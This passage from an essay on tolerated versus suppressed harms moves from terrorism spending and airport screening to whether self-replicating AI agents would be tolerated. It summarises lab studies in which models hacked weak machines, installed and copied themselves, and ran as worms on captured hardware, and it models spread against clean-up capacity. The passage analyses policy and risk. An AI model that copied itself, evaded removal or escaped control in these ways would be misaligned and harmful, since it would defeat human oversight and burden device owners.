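People have long disputed whether this fear leads to wasted money in the case of terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart think it does. They argue that officials should spend public money wherever it keeps people safest, and should treat terrorism much like other hazards while allowing for the unusual anxiety it causes. In Europe in 2016, one of the deadlier years of that decade, a person had about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of dying in a terrorist attack. Mueller and Stewart point out that a treatment for a disease with so small a risk would be unlikely to get funding priority.

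The philosopher Eran Fish quotes both men in *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism* (2023) and disagrees with them. He first objects to measuring the danger per person. He imagines a gunman about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000. If another 9,000 people join the crowd, each person's risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the gunman is exactly as dangerous as before. By contrast, if a chemical change cuts the risk from a household toxin by the same amount, fewer people will die among any given number exposed. Fish thinks terrorism resembles the gunman more than the toxin, because the number of victims depends on what terrorists want and can do, and a larger population doesn't reduce it.

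This is a good reason to distrust per-person figures, but it doesn't justify the spending. A planner can instead calculate a measure's cost per death prevented, which doesn't require dividing by the size of the population. Mueller and Stewart could make their case just as well with that figure.

Fish's second argument is moral. Driving endangers people but also benefits them, so they have reason to accept the risk a careful driver imposes. Terrorists use their victims' deaths as a means to an end, which no victim has reason to accept. Protecting people from deliberate violence is also among a state's first duties. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments may sometimes have a duty to prevent an attack, and South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to be free from violence.

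If Fish is right, governments are justified in spending more to prevent a murder than an accident, but the argument sets no limit on how much more. It also doesn't predict what governments do. The United States lived for years with armed men threatening to kill airline passengers, and few people who commit fraud, which is also a deliberate wrong, go to court.

Fish's remaining argument is that some private fear is reasonable. Someone who knows the statistics can expect to escape harm but can't be confident of it, because attacks strike at random and nothing else about that person's life rules one out. This is a better argument for being afraid than for any particular budget.

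Fish credits other writers with the argument from escalation and doesn't base his own case on it. They point out that existing security measures may be what keeps the death toll low, that quiet years don't rule out worse ones, and that terrorists keep trying to kill more people. The last point separates terrorism most clearly from traffic. Past averages are a fair guide to future road deaths because drivers aren't trying to make crashes deadlier, but a poor guide to what an adversary will do.

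A rough calculation shows that preventing one rare disaster can justify decades of spending on airport screening. Airlines and airports spent $71.56 million on screening in 1974, or about $260 million in 2002 prices. Wolff cites a mean American estimate, from about that time, of $7 million for the value of preventing one death. At that value, preventing 3,000 deaths is worth $21 billion. Screening would therefore have been worth its cost if it prevented one attack that killed 3,000 people about every 80 years, even if it did nothing else.

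Nobody in 1973 could have estimated odds like that from twelve years of hijackings, so an economist who thought the spending wasteful and an official who thought it prudent could both have reasoned well. Screening did not stop the attacks of 2001. The more expensive measures governments added afterwards would have to prevent disasters more often to justify their cost.

### Whether a workable method is enough

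People sometimes tolerate harms that they know how to reduce. Metal detectors and bag searches were available before 1973, and American engineers knew the methods that made Swedish roads safer. Governments also sometimes fight a harm when they have no workable method. The United States spent decades spreading poison to kill fire ants, and police keep raiding scam compounds that reopen elsewhere.

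Lasting suppression requires a workable method, but this is almost true by definition if people call a method workable only after it has succeeded. Sterile flies had cleared Curaçao before Florida paid for its campaign, but nobody had tried screening every passenger before 1973.

The successful methods also left the harm no refuge inside the area under control, a condition that could be checked in advance. Every hijacker had to go through an airport, and sterile male flies could seek out the last wild females in places no rancher could reach. By contrast, ants could return from an untreated field, spammers could rent another server after McColo closed, and scam operators could cross a border.

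A good method still needs someone to pay for it and nobody powerful enough to block it. Florida's ranchers helped get the money for sterile screwworm flies, and airlines blocked passenger screening for years. Methods that looked promising against the tolerated harms often lacked a sponsor like the ranchers. For example, brand owners had no claim against spammers whose goods copied no brand, and banks were not liable for scam payments sent abroad.

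Sponsors can also lose interest once a method has worked, as governments did when they let their capacity to produce sterile flies shrink.

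## Whether self-sustaining AI agents would be tolerated

In several laboratory tests during 2026, AI agents copied themselves from one computer to another without a person directing each step. As of the start of December, there appears to be no confirmed case of an agent doing this on the open internet and keeping itself running with nobody in charge. Two Anthropic researchers wrote in October that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. We can therefore only forecast whether people would tolerate such agents. Tolerance would depend partly on how fast the agents could spread and how fast anyone could remove them.

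### What the tests have shown

Researchers described this danger before any model could pose it. In 2024, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). A year later, Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks that replication would require, such as obtaining resources and staying on a machine for a long time. They found no credible threat yet, but the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly.

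Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a deliberately weak machine and install a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The Claude models could not copy themselves, so they installed an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts while running on a single data-centre chip.

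The copies could also make copies. In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction, and it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They stopped it after the third copy. Longer chains were less reliable, with a larger Qwen model succeeding in 19 percent of attempts at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers had told the models to replicate. The study therefore did not test whether models would try to copy themselves unprompted.

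In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm driven by a small open-weight model on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. Across 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, doubling about every 1.6 days if it grew at a constant rate. It ran its model on the machines it had captured, so no AI company could have cut it off. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. An ordinary worm can't do that. Conficker, for example, stopped growing when it ran out of machines with the flaws its author had chosen. The study is still under peer review, and its main results measure how far the worm spread, not how long it would have survived a determined clean-up.

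Powerful chips are expensive and their owners tend to watch them, so in a post of 12 October Anthropic looked at whether agents could run on cheap household devices instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of the results. Fifteen Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, together ran a medium-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a 300-word answer would take roughly 17 minutes. In a separate test, a very large model, GLM-5.2, installed a small model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, and no smaller open-weight model in the test completed the sequence of steps without its help.

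Small models have copied themselves between machines with powerful chips, and a large model has installed a small one on simulated household devices. But nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. Anthropic projected that small models could become capable enough to do this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it called this a rough estimate.

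Several experts thought the post overstated the danger. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considered it more a hypothetical than a prediction. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, called the threat less novel than it seems. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising but noted that nobody had independently verified them. He told AFP that people using AI to improve their own attacks were the bigger danger now, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*.

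The closest known case outside a laboratory supports Chandrasekaran's view. Google's researchers found a criminal's server running a system that read newly published software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked machines that still had them. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* doesn't mention the system copying itself. The system was autonomous during an attack, but it had an operator, who seemed to be interested in French media and education websites.

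Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a much larger claim in September. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The forecast runs to September 2027, so it has not yet failed. But the television boxes offer little evidence for it, because a swarm that took over the internet would need far better hardware. Anthropic estimated that two million infected devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak, would supply only as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip.

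### Growth against removal

A population of agents grows only if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. In an invented example, 1,000 copies exist and the number doubles every five days. (Anthropic expects a doubling time of days, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.) If nobody removed any, the population would double 12 times in 60 days and reach about 4 million.

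The growth rate g is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a day. If people remove copies at a constant rate δ, the number after t days is

N(t) = 1,000 × e^((g − δ)t)

and the average copy lasts 1/δ days. The number falls only if δ is greater than g, so copies must last less than 7.2 days on average.

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | about 4 million |
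| 0.05 | 20 days | about 200,000 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 days | about 3,000 |
| 0.16 | 6.3 days | about 280 |

With a removal rate of 0.12, the population still triples in 60 days, even though clean-up prevents more than 99.9 percent of the copies that would otherwise exist by then. With a rate of 0.16, the population shrinks, but takes more than ten months to fall from 1,000 copies to one. If people stopped paying for clean-up before then, the population would grow back.

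Owners have never cleaned up neglected devices at close to these rates. After Conficker peaked, the number of infected computers fell by only about 0.13 percent a day, although that figure is net of new infections. Defenders also pay for every machine they clean, whereas Guan and colleagues note that each new infection costs an attacker nothing, because the captured machines supply the computing power.

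Growth would slow down eventually, because suitable devices would run out. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could support about 133,000 copies of the model from its television-box test, with 15 devices sharing each copy. Let K be the largest number of copies that the available devices can support, and suppose growth slows steadily as the population approaches K. The number then settles at

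N* = K(1 − δ/g)

With K at 133,000 and a removal rate of 0.12 per day, the population would be about 18,000 copies. People would remove about 2,100 a day, and about as many new ones would appear. This would fit the description of a tolerated endemic harm, since the population would stay roughly level while people managed it. It would also be close to collapse, because raising the removal rate by about a sixth would eventually end it.

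Tom's Hardware doubts that such a population could get started. It calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by one agent, even at the fastest setup time that Anthropic estimated. But agents would work in parallel. In the invented example, 1,000 copies would become two million in about 55 days if nobody removed any. Tom's Hardware's stronger objection is that moving files of several gigabytes between household devices would create a lot of traffic that is easy to detect. Anthropic also thinks that agents would have to trade speed for stealth, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. In the formula, faster copying raises g but probably also raises δ.

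Cooperation between agents could make their numbers harder to predict. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe a population of N agents that work together to add new members. If p(N) is their chance of success in a given period, κ is the number of agents that each member adds after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost in the same period, the population grows when

κ × p(N) > μ

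Larger groups can search more possibilities and share what they find, so the agents' success rate, p(N), rises with the group's size, N. A small group may therefore die out while a larger group of identical agents grows. In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10 percent of the time but would need a 20 percent success rate to grow in number. With a modest gain from cooperation, the population starts growing once it has more than about 463 members.

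Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and say it can't show whether any real population is near such a threshold. They also assume that defenders are no more likely to detect an agent in a large population than in a small one, which may be wrong. If there is a threshold, people could suppress the agents without finding every copy, because a population pushed below it would shrink without further help. Sterile males put the last wild screwworms at a similar disadvantage. A threshold would also make a low, steady number of agents less reassuring, since a sudden addition could start rapid growth.

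### Three kinds of agent

Whether each of the eight factors favours tolerance depends on what the agents are like. The table applies the factors to three imagined cases. As in the comparison of past harms, "Yes" means that the factor favours tolerance.

| Factor | Slow agents on neglected devices | Agents traced to a named developer | Agents that become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse loss | yes | partly | at first |
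| No identified deaths | yes | yes | unclear |
| Private mitigation | partly | partly | less as they improve |
| No culprit to stop | yes | no | partly |
| People benefit from the source | no | partly | no |
| No workable method | partly | partly | not at first, but perhaps later |
| Little fear of escalation | partly | no | no |
| Familiar | not at first | no | no |

These entries are guesses about harms that have not happened, so they are less certain than the entries for hijacking or spam. A population of agents could also move from one column to another, for example if investigators traced a slow agent to its developer years after it had spread.

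### Slow agents on neglected devices

If agents ran on old television boxes and cameras, spread slowly, and funded themselves through petty fraud, most people would never notice them. Someone who lost £50 to a fake seller would ask the bank for a refund without knowing or caring whether a human had written the advertisement.

These agents would probably earn little. TechRadar reports that Anthropic suggested an agent could support itself by selling its model's output through a freelancing service. Google's researchers found criminals reselling stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of 15 television boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, worth a third of a cent at the lowest price and 84 cents at the highest. A small, slow model would be unlikely to get more than the lowest price. The agents could still keep running,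 because the owners of the boxes would be paying for the electricity.

The case for tolerance rests largely on a comparison with computer viruses. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this comparison to agents that consist of a few text files and use an outside AI model to do their thinking, which makes them much easier to copy than a whole model. The essay predicts that they would cause harm in similar ways to viruses and be similarly hard to shut down, but describes them as unlikely to threaten human survival. People have lived with viruses for decades, so they might treat these agents as another background nuisance for filters and security companies to handle. Anthropic's post also tells readers to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", as Tom's Guide reports, although it recommends making devices harder to infect as well.

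Botnets support this comparison, since millions of devices remain infected despite arrests and seizures. Agents that run without a central server would be even harder to remove. The FBI could delete PlugX from thousands of American computers because every copy received commands from a single address. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested has no single address, since each captured machine with a suitable chip can direct others.

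But people came to tolerate Conficker only after volunteers had blocked its author from controlling it, so the program could no longer change. Tolerating an agent that can read about new flaws and try new methods would mean accepting a risk that the remaining Conficker infections no longer posed.

The type of machine also matters, because an agent on a television box costs its owner almost nothing, while one on a powerful chip may cost a great deal. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, dealt with cases in 2026 in which criminals used victims' cloud computing and AI accounts to run up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day. In the worst cases, losses reached $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. A company facing such a bill will act quickly, and cloud providers have an interest in helping it. People would therefore fight hardest against the agents with the best hardware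 and tolerate the ones that could do the least. This could last for years, as long as agents on weak hardware remained weak.

### Agents with a developer to blame

Suppose investigators trace a population of agents to a well-known AI company, whose model escaped during a test. The case for suppression is stronger in this scenario. The agents would be new and alarming, and officials would have someone to question, sue and regulate. The break-ins of 2026 brought inquiries and a lawsuit even though OpenAI could switch its agents off. The reaction would presumably have been stronger if it had been unable to do so.

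Blaming the company would not necessarily remove the agents, however. If every copy depended on a model running on the company's own servers, the company could stop them all by refusing their requests, just as one order took Waymo's whole fleet off California's freeways. If the copies carried their own model, punishing the company would affect only what it did next. Three men pleaded guilty over the Mirai botnet, but other people kept using its published code. Officials might therefore impose strict controls on laboratories and still leave device owners and security companies to deal with the escaped copies. The new laws would look like suppression, even though little would change for the owner of an infected camera.

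Blame would be harder to assign if the model were open-weight. Anyone can download the models that spread themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues. If an unknown person turned such a model into a worm, the model's developer could say it had only published a general-purpose tool. Governments could restrict the publication of capable models, but that would burden many people who use them for ordinary work. Those users could object much as Cincinnati's voters did to speed governors on every car. Restrictions would also do nothing about models people had already downloaded.

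Developers have not always treated replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's safety policy once listed replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the company had removed it from that list by early 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI had moved it to a research category that doesn't affect releases. Both changes came before the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do after a real escape. But they suggest that a danger can be new and widely discussed without leading to burdensome measures, as hijacking was in the 1960s.

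Fear may be a stronger force, and it can arise before any agent has done much harm. In November 2026, separate technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he said he was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators pointed to problems such as a router installation and a software bug. If people suspect AI agents when a router fails, a real outbreak could easily become a trigger event, even if it did little damage.

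That suspicion could also hinder suppression. Repeated false alarms might make officials slower to believe a true one. Some people in the White House and Silicon Valley already accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stirring up fear to win rules that would hold back smaller rivals, according to NDTV. They would have reason to doubt a warning from either company.

Even a frightened government would need someone to keep funding the work. Cloud providers and banks are organised and would bear concentrated losses, so they are the most likely to take the role that ranchers had in the campaign against the screwworm. But they would mostly want to protect their own systems. A bank wants to stop agents from opening accounts, and a cloud provider wants them off its chips. Neither gains much from removing an agent from a stranger's television box, and device makers that have already been paid for the boxes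 gain even less. Without public money or a legal duty on manufacturers, valuable systems would probably be well protected while agents persisted elsewhere.

### Why tolerance might not last

People can tolerate a harm more easily if they expect it to stay roughly steady. A population of AI agents might stay level for a year and then grow because the agents had improved.

A small improvement in models could turn a shrinking population of copies into a growing one. In the invented example, people who removed copies at a rate of 0.14 a day would barely shrink a population that, without removals, doubled every five days. If better models cut that doubling time to four days, g would rise to 0.173. Despite the same removal effort, the population would then double about every three weeks until it began to run out of devices, and by the earlier formula it would settle at about 26,000 copies.

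Self-sustaining agents could improve in several ways. Anthropic's researchers expect household devices to gain computing power while capable models become smaller. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly, since copies that happen to spread better would leave more copies. An agent might also replace its model with a newer published one, so progress made for ordinary customers would also strengthen agents that nobody owns.

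Spam and fraud are the best evidence that a harm can adapt and still be bearable, because spammers and fraudsters have kept changing their methods without making email or ordinary banking unusable. Defenders can use better AI too, and Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker reaches them. Defenders would need the owners' permission or a change in the law to send such a program into other people's machines, but companies could use it on their own networks straight away.

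Evolution might make some agents less troublesome. People would first remove the copies that slowed a device down or stole large sums, so the surviving copies would tend to be quiet. The trade-off between speed and stealth would also favour quiet copies. But a quiet agent is safe to tolerate only if it stays quiet, and one that had spread widely without attracting attention could do more damage if its behaviour changed. Someone could also take control of it, as Sekoia feared might happen to the abandoned PlugX botnet.

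The instability argument is therefore a reason to keep measuring the agents, but it doesn't prove that tolerance must fail. It would be much stronger if researchers found real populations growing despite a constant clean-up effort, or agents moving from household devices to powerful chips. If the numbers stayed level for several years while models improved, the comparison with spam would be more convincing.

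A more serious difficulty is that people may decide to suppress the agents too late. The United States tolerated hijacking for more than a decade without losing much of its ability to stop it, because hijackers in 1973 still had to walk through an airport. But the fire ant spread over far more land in the twenty years between the first small control programme and the national campaign.

AI agents would resemble the ants in this respect, but on a much shorter timescale. The earlier calculation assumed that people could remove a constant share of the copies, as automatic updates might. Investigators who must find each copy, obtain a warrant or contact an owner can remove only a certain number a day. If they can handle M copies a day, they can shrink the population only while

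g × N < M

If the agents doubled every five days, a team that could remove at most 1,000 copies a day could shrink the population only if it started before there were about 7,200 copies. A population of 1,000 would pass that size in about two weeks. After that, even with full public support, copies would be added faster than the team could remove them, until the agents began to run out of devices.

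Past trigger events rarely produced a response that fast. Even universal passenger screening, which used existing equipment, began eight weeks after Flight 49. In the invented example, if no agents were removed for eight weeks and there were enough devices, the number of agents would grow more than 2,000-fold.

The delay would be less dangerous if the agents that caused the alarm were slow, or if governments had prepared methods that work on a large share of devices at once. Qazinform reports that Anthropic recommends stronger device security, watching for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines. Internet providers could do much of this without knowing which agent they were dealing with, and the work would also reduce ordinary botnets. But it would cost money before any named victim or famous incident had created support for it. A small, early outbreak that frightened people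 might win more support than years of warnings, provided the agents were still few enough to remove.
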